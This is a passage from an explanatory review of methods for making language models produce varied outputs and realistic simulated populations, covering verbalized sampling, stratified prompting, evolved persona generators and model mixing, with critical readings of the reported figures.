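Standard VS scored 1.6 times as high as direct prompting for stories, 1.9 times as high for poems and 2.1 times as high for jokes. In one published example, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". All three stories from direct prompting opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With VS, one story was about an email from a childhood friend, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-dance.

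Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality of the texts. On average, standard VS scored about one point lower than direct prompting on poems and jokes and three points lower on stories, where list prompting had nearly as large a drop. The results varied widely between models. With VS-CoT, GPT-4.1's diversity on poems rose from 10.6 to 25.6 while its quality fell from 68.6 to 60.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both, with diversity rising from 13.4 to 29.4 and quality from 65.6 to 73.4.

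People also noticed the added variety. For each task, Zhang and colleagues chose one model and ten topics, and 30 paid annotators rated how much the two outputs in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompting | List prompting | Standard VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

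List prompting achieved nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories. Each score comes from only 30 pairs, and a single annotator rated most of them. In the subset that several people rated, they agreed much less on poems than on stories and jokes.

VS also reduced the loss of variety in Tulu-3, the open model whose poems became less diverse at each stage of post-training. After DPO, direct prompting retained 23.8% of the base model's diversity score, and VS retained about 66.8%. With VS, the score still fell from the base model's 45.4% to about 30% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it then stayed near 30% while the score for direct prompting halved. Different sets of poems can have similar diversity scores, so this result can't show that VS brings back what the base model would have written.

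Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from VS as smaller ones, based on poems from two pairs of models. With VS-CoT, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained more than twice as much as their smaller versions. But with standard VS, GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini (4.6 points compared with 6.4). On stories and jokes, the smaller model in both pairs gained slightly more from standard VS, so it is doubtful that the benefit generally grows with model size.

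Verbalized sampling adds little to the cost of generating 1,000 personas, because a researcher can keep all five from each call and pays extra mainly for the longer instructions. But a researcher who needs a single reply pays for five, discards four and waits longer. This happens at every turn of a simulated conversation, and Zhang and colleagues left VS-CoT and VS-Multi out of their dialogue tests because of the expense.

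### Simulated donors

The test closest to answering in persona used PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations between people doing a paid online task. In each, one participant tries to persuade another to donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues removed conversations with inconsistent donation amounts and kept 200 of the remaining 939 for testing.

In each test case, one model played the person being persuaded, using that participant's persona, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. With verbalized sampling, the model playing the participant wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and software chose one to continue the conversation. In one version, the model decided how many candidates to write, and each was equally likely to be chosen. In the other, the model always wrote five, and the software drew one using the probabilities the model had stated.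 For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the persuaded participants' replies from the other 739 conversations.

The table compares simulated and real donations using two measures, each averaged over nine chat models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the simulated and real donations. If 50% of people and 20% of simulated people give nothing, the gap at zero is 0.3. The other measure is the average difference between each simulated donation and the matching person's.

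| Method | KS statistic | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.423 | 0.685 |
| List prompting | 0.323 | 0.662 |
| VS, five candidates, weighted draw | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| VS, model chooses the number, even draw | 0.213 | 0.636 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.608 |

The averages in the paper's appendix are lower, at 0.390 for direct prompting and 0.198 for the better version of VS. They match the averages for only seven of the models, leaving out Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, which had the two worst scores under direct prompting. VS cuts the KS statistic by about half in both sets of averages.

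GPT-4.1 with VS had a slightly lower error per person than the fine-tuned model (0.579 compared with 0.608), but its distribution was further from the human one, with a best KS statistic of 0.211 compared with 0.119. The paper also describes the two as matching, which is true only of the error per person. Only DeepSeek-R1 came as close to the human distribution as the fine-tuned model, at 0.114. Two random samples of 200 from the same population would differ by more than about 0.14 at most 5% of the time. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and the fine-tuned model are therefore compatible with a perfect match, but those for the other eight chat models are not.

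While the KS statistic fell by half, the error per person fell by only 7%. A simulation can match the overall distribution without predicting each person's choice correctly. Suppose half of the participants give nothing and half give $1. If every simulated participant gives nothing, the average error is 50 cents. If half of them give $1 but the software picks that half at random, the distribution is correct, but the average error is still 50 cents.

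Similarly, VS seems to have made the spread of donations more realistic without identifying who would give more. The fine-tuned model's error was only a little lower, so the personas may contain little information about how much someone donates. If so, no method could do much better than match the overall distribution. The simulated donors would still be of little use for studying which people respond to persuasion.

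The simulated participants also wrote differently from the real ones. Distinct words made up 42% of the words in real participants' replies, compared with 18% with direct prompting, 27% with the better version of VS and 40% with the fine-tuned model. The real replies read at about a grade 3.6 level and the fine-tuned model's at 3.5. VS replies read at about 5.2, no simpler than those from direct prompting.

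The published examples suggest how VS changed the conversations. A participant simulated with VS offered 10 cents, then withdrew the offer because money for groceries was tight that week. A participant simulated with direct prompting agreed to give $1, then exchanged thanks and good wishes with the persuader until the conversation ended.

The comparison with people is also complicated because the real participants talked to other people, not to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may be more or less persuasive than those people, which would shift the donations even if the simulated participants were perfect. The fine-tuned model's good result makes a large shift unlikely, but its training on real replies could have compensated for a smaller one.

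### How much comes from the list alone

VS asks for several answers and their probabilities, so comparing it with direct prompting can't show which request helps. Comparing it with list prompting is more informative, because list prompting asks for several answers without probabilities. The table gives list prompting's improvement over direct prompting as a share of standard VS's improvement. The donation test didn't include standard VS, so its row uses the version of VS with the lower KS statistic.

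| Task | Measure | Share achieved by list prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a die | KL divergence from an even draw | 97% |
| Naming items, such as US states | Share of valid answers found | 95% |
| Jokes | Semantic diversity score | 85% |
| Poems | Semantic diversity score | 66% |
| Stories | Semantic diversity score | 59% |
| Donations | KS statistic | 48% |

For short answers, nearly all of the gain over direct prompting came from asking for a list. Across 40 naming questions, direct prompting produced 10% of the valid answers in 100 attempts, list prompting 64% and standard VS 67%. VS had a larger advantage over list prompting on longer texts, which resemble personas more closely. It scored higher than list prompting with seven of the nine models on poems and with all nine on stories.

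That advantage doesn't require the stated probabilities to be accurate. The diversity scores for poems and stories include every candidate, whatever its probability. In the donation test, all nine models came closer to the human distribution when the software gave every candidate the same chance instead of weighting them by the stated probabilities. The two versions also differed in the number of candidates, so the comparison isn't clean. But if the probabilities had been a good guide to how people reply, the weighted draw should have had an advantage.

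Asking for probabilities could still help by changing what the model writes. A model that has to label one reply 0.40 and another 0.05 may include an unusual reply that it would leave out of an ordinary list. The ready-made VS prompt also tells the model to sample at random, and that instruction alone could have the same effect.

Results from other researchers are less favourable to VS. Luo and colleagues found a large gain over ordinary sampling on NoveltyBench, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that VS performed about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse, so they left it out of their main experiments.

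Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the different answers, counting each one once, and divides by the highest possible total. A reward model scores the quality of open-ended answers. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and on 92 open-ended requests. They tried two wordings. One adds a sentence to the user's request, asking for all the answers the model can think of, and the other is a system prompt based on the original VS prompt. The table shows the coverage percentages after 50 answers.

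| Model and wording | Fixed answers: list | Fixed answers: with probabilities | Open-ended: list | Open-ended: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, added sentence | 89.8 | 84.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added sentence | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, system prompt | 72.0 | 79.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

With the system prompt, asking for probabilities helped slightly or made no difference, apart from a larger gain for Llama on fixed answers. It usually lowered the score with the added sentence. The choice between the two wordings mattered more than the probabilities. For GPT-4o, the added sentence without probabilities scored about 22 points higher on fixed answers than the system prompt did with or without them. Whether VS looks better or worse could therefore depend on which list prompt a researcher compares it with.

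The two groups ran different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer instead of five or 20 per call. They also tested an older commercial model and a small open one, and their measure rewards quality as well as variety. Neither group asked the models to describe people.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers get worse when a model lists them in one call, as it does in VS. They collected 50 answers to each of a set of requests from real users and averaged the results over 18 open models. Asking for all the answers at once, instead of one per call, raised the number of different answers from about 14 to 28 but lowered the average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Quality also declined further down each list, and on the 92 open-ended requests the listed answers were about two-thirds shorter. If the same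 happens with personas, the fifth person in a list may get a less detailed and less careful biography than the first.

### What the stated probabilities mean

A stated probability of 0.30 has a clear meaning for a survey question with five options, and researchers can check it against real answers. VS did fairly well in such a test by Jang and colleagues. The meaning is much less clear for a life story. If a base model's log-probability averages −2 nats per token, a 200-token biography has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, so no particular biography could have a probability of 8%.

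Each percentage can only refer to a kind of person, but the reply doesn't define the kind. The hygienist's 8% could be the share of people who are hygienists, who live in Tulsa, or who are women working in health care. These groups differ greatly in size, and some overlap with other candidates' groups. A researcher could treat the numbers as a rough ranking from ordinary to unusual, but can't check them as percentages.

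Chen and Kumar used VS to sample life stories from the tail of the distribution, but details still recurred across the stories. A low stated probability therefore did not make the stories' style unusual. Chen and Kumar report no comparison with stories from direct prompting, so VS may have reduced the repetition without ending it. VS may well have changed the events more than the style. The prompt can lead a model to describe an unusual life, but the model still writes each sentence with token probabilities that favour its usual phrases.

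Even when the options are fixed, a model can state probabilities that are consistent but inaccurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a traveller's age group and education, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. They used nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and ran similar tests with restaurants and consumer products.

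Each model's favourite destinations settled after a few replies, but different models had different favourites. Huang and colleagues measured the disagreement with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. Between Llama models of different sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the divergence ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Their agreement on the five most likely destinations was below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing details in the prompt, such as the traveller's background, produced smaller divergences, from 0.13 to 0.33.

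A researcher who repeats the request with one model could therefore get steady figures and trust them, even though a model of another size would give equally steady but very different ones. At most one of these conflicting distributions can be close to what real travellers choose. Huang and colleagues measured consistency rather than accuracy, so their results don't show which model, if any, comes closest.

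The disagreement also casts some doubt on the argument behind VS. If each tuned model's stated probabilities matched its base model's, the Llama base models would have to disagree just as strongly. That is possible, but models in one family usually learn from similar text.

The stated distributions also left out most of the options. For flights from Indianapolis, one reply from Llama-3.3-70B gave a non-zero probability to only 19 of the 300 airports, and 20 replies together covered 32. If a researcher drew 1,000 travellers from that single reply, they would all fly to one of those 19 airports.

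### Variety from the tails

When Zhang and colleagues lowered the probability threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity increased in all three creative writing tasks. They present this as an advantage because a user can adjust variety through the prompt, without changing the temperature. But a simulated population can be too varied, and without data on real people, a researcher can't know which threshold gives the right amount of variety.

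Excluding everything above a threshold also removes the most common kinds of people. Suppose a population has four common types that each make up 15% of people, and 20 rare types that each make up 2%. A threshold of 0.10 rules out the common types. If the model follows the instruction and chooses evenly among the rest, each rare type makes up 5% of the simulated population.

| Population | Effective number of types (1 ÷ collision probability) | TV from people |
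|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 0 |
| Only one of the common types | 1 | 0.85 |
| Only types below the threshold | 20 | 0.60 |

Sampling the tails improves on complete collapse, lowering total variation distance from 0.85 to 0.60. But the simulated population has twice the effective variety of the real one, and it has no members of the groups that make up 60% of the real population.

In practice, models probably don't follow the instruction so well. It requires them to choose at random among unlikely people, and GPT-4o handled that kind of choice badly in single calls. A model may instead keep producing the same few unusual people, much as models began repeating new numbers and names when researchers banned their usual ones. Keeping five candidates per call would reduce this problem but not remove it.

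Sampling from the full distribution keeps the common types, but at best it reproduces how often different people appear in the model's pretraining text, which is the wrong target for a survey. Writers mention some occupations and places far more often than their share of the population would suggest, and the close match for US states was with their frequency in text, not with where Americans live. A researcher who knows the real shares from a census can check the simulated population against them, or assign the attributes in those proportions and have the model write only the rest of each biography.

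## Trials that supply the variety from outside the model

Chat models are bad at choosing at random, which ordinary software does easily, but they can write a plausible biography of almost anyone a prompt describes. Several groups therefore let a program, a dataset or an automated search decide how the people in a population differ, and use the model only to write each person's description.

Suppose a program draws an occupation, a state and an age for each of 1,000 people, such as a 58-year-old welder in Idaho. If the model follows the prompt, the program determines the mix of these attributes. But the model still chooses everything else, and Xiao and colleagues found that personas with widely varied attributes can still give much the same answers.

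### Drawing attributes by program

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built 743,010 personas this way in *PersonaFactory*. They wanted chatbot training data that sounds more like real users, who make typos, mix languages and write in lower case. Their program combines lists of 177 countries, 599 regions within them, and 575 occupations. Three open models then write the rest of each profile, including hobbies, typing habits and a sample message.

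In early profiles, the occupations followed national stereotypes. Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, and Eastern European and Asian ones worked disproportionately in agriculture. Doan and colleagues therefore made the program draw the occupation independently of the region.

Independent draws also remove real differences between regions. Suppose farmers make up 40% of workers in one region and 5% in another of equal size. If the program draws everyone's occupation from the combined figures, farmers make up 22.5% of both. The overall share is correct, but the population is useless for studying how the regions differ. If the program instead gives every occupation on the list the same chance, glassblowers become as common as shop assistants. Neither problem matters much for training data that should include many kinds of users, but both would distort a survey.

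Another language model checked the profiles for coherence, plausibility and stereotypes. About 95% passed, and the model flagged only 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping. A check like this could also remove unusual but possible people, such as the accountant with no education that HER-32B refused to play.

Assigning an attribute doesn't guarantee that it appears in the text. When models rewrote real and synthetic chat messages in the personas' styles, they nearly always followed the emoji habits but followed the punctuation and capitalization habits only moderately well. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but barely shrank for those who write briefly.

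Nvidia's Nemotron Personas, a collection of 100,000 personas, takes its proportions from American demographic statistics. A population drawn from it should have roughly the right number of welders and preserve the links between attributes that the statistics record. But the statistics don't record how trusting or anxious the welders are, so the model has to supply their temperaments.

### Dividing a request into strata

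A researcher may not have a list of attributes for every request. *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024) has the model find the divisions itself. In the paper's opening example, a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. In another set of 100 replies, it chose rock 88 times and paper once, and gave two invalid moves.

Their method borrows from stratified sampling, in which pollsters divide a population into groups and sample from each. It has three steps:

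1. The model suggests questions that divide the possible answers, as in the game Twenty Questions.
2. It estimates how the answers are distributed across the resulting groups.
3. The method draws a group at random in those proportions and adds its description to the prompt.

If a model is asked to name one of the Great Lakes, a useful question would be whether the lake lies entirely within the United States. Only Lake Michigan, one of the five, does, so the model should estimate a 20% chance of "yes". If the prompt then includes "yes", Lake Michigan is the only correct answer, even if the model would otherwise almost always name Lake Superior.

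Wong and colleagues report up to five times the coverage of ordinary sampling on CoverageQA, their set of questions with several correct answers. Their story outlines at a temperature of 0 were about as far apart in embedding space as ordinarily sampled outlines at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0 removes randomness from the model's sampling, so the variety must have come from the changes to the prompt.

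The random draw has to happen outside the model, since GPT-4o failed even when Jang and colleagues gave it a correct procedure. Software can also set the counts exactly, for example by making 700 of 1,000 personas homeowners. Giving each persona a 70% chance of being a homeowner would typically miss that number by about 14 in either direction.

The estimates in the second step are a weak point for simulated populations. The model can easily work out that one Great Lake in five is entirely American, but it may be wrong about how many Americans distrust their doctor. A researcher with survey data could use the real proportions instead.

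### Evolving a persona generator

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind spread personas across attitudes instead of demographics. They wanted a program that takes any short scenario, such as American anxiety during the Cold War, and produces a varied population for it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first expands the scenario into a questionnaire with two or three attitude axes. For a scenario about job losses to AI in 2035, the axes are how far people see AI as a threat and how far they see it as an opportunity. The generator then works in two stages. The first writes a short description of each person, including a position on each axis, and considers the whole population together so that it can make people differ from one another. The second expands each description into a full persona in a separate call, and these calls can run in parallel.

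One of the three starting versions of the program chose the positions with quasi-random numbers, which fill a space more evenly than ordinary random draws. A language model then wrote a persona from these numbers. Alfie Bell, a published persona from a later version, has worked for decades at a Ministry of Technological Oversight and scores 0.977 for trust in institutions, 0.057 for perception of inequality, and 0.310 for support for radical change.

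The researchers then improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly changes code and the Versions that score best are kept. Over 500 rounds, Gemini changed the prompts and sampling rules, sometimes following an instruction to suggest "a crazy idea". Each version produced 25 personas per questionnaire, and Gemma 3 27B answered as each of them. AlphaEvolve kept versions based on six measures of how widely the answers spread. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little compute to run.

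Coverage here is the share of all possible positions on the axes that lie close to at least one persona, whether or not real people hold those positions. The researchers set the distance that counts as close so that 25 ideally spaced personas would cover 99% of the space. Xiao and colleagues use the term "coverage" differently.

The table compares the best evolved generator with four alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the diversity prompts, the Concordia generator writes formative memories for each persona, and the last method gives the model only a name. The first column covers ten new questionnaires. The other two columns compare the Big Five personality test answers of 100 personas per method with those of 1,000 real people.

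| Method | Coverage of possible attitudes | Coverage of real people's answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.82 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.73 | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Diversity prompts | 0.65 | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Concordia generator | 0.49 | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 0.44 | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved generator scored best on every measure in the table, and 98% of its personas fell within the range of real answers. This is better evidence than a rise in diversity alone, because a population can be diverse without resembling real people. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that aiming for breadth also brought the population closer to the human distribution.

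Part of the advantage could come from spread alone, because the comparison didn't include 100 points scattered evenly over the five traits. The generator also takes the axes as input, which presumably included the traits the test would measure, while Nvidia wrote its personas for general use. And although the search never used the Big Five test, the test was one of four examples given to Gemini for writing the training questionnaires.

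Some personas contain the scores that the questionnaire is meant to measure. Elias, a former electrician who lost his job to automation, says in his description that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". AGI Threat Appraisal is one of the questionnaire's axes, so Gemma can get the expected answer by reading the number. Gemma also wrote the personas it answered as in the main tests, which may have made the descriptions easier to follow. The program still worked when the researchers replaced Gemma with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5 27B, with coverage of 0.75 and 0.81 respectively.

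The measure also misses much of what makes people different. The researchers averaged each persona's answers on each axis, leaving only two or three numbers per persona in the main tests. A persona that answers 3 to every question on an axis therefore looks the same as one that alternates between 1 and 5. These averages would not reveal the loss of dimensions that Xiao and colleagues found.

Two open-ended tests gave some evidence beyond questionnaires. In a simulated car crash, personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some personas from the evolved generator lost their tempers, and one argument escalated until a driver demanded the police. When asked to tell jokes, personas from the other methods kept returning to skeletons, atoms and "Old man Hemlock". Hemlock is also the name Gemma 3 27B adopted when Mozo Quesada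 and colleagues banned its usual names.

Most of the tests used only 25 personas. In a test with 100, the evolved generator's coverage was 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the diversity prompts and 0.31 for Nemotron. Coverage fell for every method because the distance that counts as close shrinks as the population grows. The Nemotron result looks wrong because the average distance between two of its personas fell from 2.56 to 0.90, and sample size shouldn't affect the average distance between randomly chosen people. The paper doesn't explain the drop, so this comparison isn't reliable evidence of how much better the generator is than Nemotron at larger sizes.

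### Every kind of person, or the right number of each

The generator is designed to include every kind of person, however rare, while Nemotron is designed to match how common each kind is. Paglieri and colleagues argue that breadth is the better goal for testing a product, because rare users often cause the most serious failures. If 2% of customers would refuse to use a new product, a representative random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

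A researcher who needs realistic totals can generate an even spread of personas first, then weight each one by how common its kind is. For example, if a program makes 250 personas of each of four kinds, each persona's weight is its kind's real share divided by 25%, the kind's share in the simulation.

| Kind of customer | Real share | Personas | Weight | Would abandon the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
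| Enthusiast | 20% | 250 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Supporter | 50% | 250 | 2.00 | 20% |
| Sceptic | 28% | 250 | 1.12 | 40% |
| Refuser | 2% | 250 | 0.08 | 90% |

Without weights, 40% of the simulated customers would abandon the product. With weights, the figure is 25%, which is correct for these shares. Weighting reduces precision, so the 1,000 personas estimate that figure about as well as 670 in the right proportions would, but the researcher has 250 refusers to study instead of 20.

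This correction doesn't work on a collapsed population. If the population contains only supporters, no weighting can add refusers, which is the strongest argument for seeking breadth first. Paglieri and colleagues similarly write that a population with full coverage can be resampled to match any target.

The real shares may be unknown. A census records how many people are over 60, but not how many would refuse a product that doesn't exist yet. Finding that out would take the survey that the simulation was meant to replace. Weighting by age and sex alone can't correct the mix of attitudes within each group.

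Full coverage also quickly becomes impossible as the number of attitudes grows. With three levels per attitude, two attitudes give nine kinds of people and ten give 59,049. A generator that spreads people over a few attitudes leaves everything else about them to the model. Even the evolved generator covered only 63% of the human distribution on five personality traits, and weighting can't restore the people it missed.

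### Choosing personas that are far apart

The personas that best represent a population may not produce the widest range of answers. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested this on creative tasks with sets of five personas. They compared selecting people from an existing pool with generating new ones, and filling the space of personas with seeking its edges. All four combinations rely on distances between embeddings of the persona descriptions:

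- To fill the space by selection, an algorithm finds the five personas that bring 90% of the pool within the smallest possible distance of at least one of them.
- To seek the edges by selection, it finds the five whose two closest members are as far apart as possible.
- To fill the space by generation, a program divides it into 1,024 cells, has a language model write new personas, and samples equally often from every cell it has reached.
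- To seek the edges by generation, a model repeatedly rewrites isolated personas, with written feedback on how isolated the results are, and the program keeps those that are isolated enough.

The table shows how different the resulting sets were. The distances have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

| How the personas were chosen | Share of personas near one of the five | Smallest distance between two |
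|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 58.9% | 13.7 |
| Selected to fill the space | 90.1% | 10.5 |
| Selected from the edges | 0.5% | 21.0 |
| Generated to fill the space | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| Generated at the edges | 0.2% | 24.4 |

Persona sets generated at the edges are almost useless for representing a population, since hardly anyone resembles their members. But they led to more varied answers. In one test, which asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a tin can, the spread of the answers' embeddings was 1.42 without personas, 1.54 with random ones, and 2.53 with personas generated at the edges.

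The increase from 1.42 to 2.53 is the 78.8% gain in the paper's abstract. The gain over random personas was 64.3%, which better isolates the benefit of choosing personas carefully. A model judge rated the answers about 5% less useful, and 98.5% of them were still valid.

A prompt designed to encourage creativity increased the spread more than the personas did. Moon and colleagues report that adding the edge personas to this prompt increased the spread by 18.6%, to 6.11, which implies that the prompt alone reached about 5.2. The combination scored 3.38 for usefulness, compared with 4.30 for the ordinary request. Someone who only wants varied ideas may therefore get more from changing the instructions than from adding personas.

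The algorithms guarantee spread only among the persona descriptions. Across 14 versions of the uses test, sets whose personas were farther apart tended to give more varied answers, with a correlation of 0.40. The 90% interval, from −0.19 to 0.78, includes zero, so this test alone doesn't establish a relationship. On a set of open-ended requests from real users, the correlation was 0.55, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.81. When the pool and distance measure were the same, switching from an algorithm that fills the space to one that seeks its edges always increased the variety of the answers.

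Searching for distant embeddings is a risky way to build a simulated population, because a description can be far from the others due to an unusual topic or style rather than an unusual person. The study evaluated the results as ideas and didn't compare the personas' answers with those of real people.

### Mixing models

Using several models to write the personas or their answers could also add variety, but only if the models tend to produce different outputs. In the earlier survey question with human shares of 40/30/20/10, a model that always gives the first option has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.6 from the human answers, and one that always gives the second has a TV of 0.7. An even mixture of the two has a TV of 0.3. If both models always gave the first option, the mixture's TV would still be 0.6.

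Models sometimes differ in the answer they give most often. When Jang and colleagues asked six models for a number from 1 to 100, there were five different most common answers among them. But even if each model produced a different persona, six fully collapsed models could produce only six personas.

Models may agree much more on open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to 100 requests from real users. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real diversity if their training has too much in common.

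A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Unrelated replies score between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a reference for the scale. Replies to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they would score higher than unrelated replies even if their ideas differed.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar replies to the same request are when they express different ideas. They identified such replies using either clusters of embeddings or labels from a language model. The median similarity between them was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement between models therefore comes from answering the same request. This doesn't explain all of it, since pairs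 in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study collected replies from people, so it is unclear how similar human replies would be.

Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence of a shared favourite. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The replies appeared to form two groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%), ahead of the weaver (13.6%) and many rarer ones. A river also appeared in 90.2% of the replies that the original researchers had collected from 43 open models.

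Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the description of two groups, but not the concentration on rivers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other requests may benefit more from mixing models. Much of the extra variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. A river appeared in 85.1% of replies with only one metaphor, even with models from three companies included.

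Liu and colleagues tried choosing one model for each request instead of mixing all the models. Their router is a small classifier that predicts which of 18 open models will give the best set of 50 answers. The table shows diversity coverage, which adds up the quality of the different answers, for requests like those in the router's training data.

| Choice of model | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
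| A random model for each request | 18.1% |
| Best single model for all requests | 23.8% |
| Router's choice for each request | 26.3% |
| Best possible choice for each request | 33.0% |

The models have different strengths, but the router captured only about a quarter of the possible gain over the best single model. On a different set of requests, it scored 39.3% compared with 38.6%, which was not a significant difference. Another version of the router scored 40.7% on those requests.

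Splitting the 50 answers between the router's top two choices raised the scores to 26.7% and 42.2%. Mixing more models did not clearly help. In a small test on ten requests, coverage was 27.1% with the best model alone, 27.0% with the best two, and 22.5% with all 18. The same mixture of 18 scored 24.3% in another run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The best single model for variety was the smallest OLMo-2, with one billion parameters. It gave about 43 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. For a simulated population, many varied but low-quality biographies might be worse than fewer good ones.

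A router would add little variety when a researcher repeats one request to invent a person, because it would send the request to the same model every time. A mixture could help in that case, but these studies didn't test one on personas. Doan and colleagues did divide their personas equally among three models, which they chose for their strengths in different regions and languages. Their program had already drawn the countries and occupations, so the variety in those didn't depend on differences between the models.
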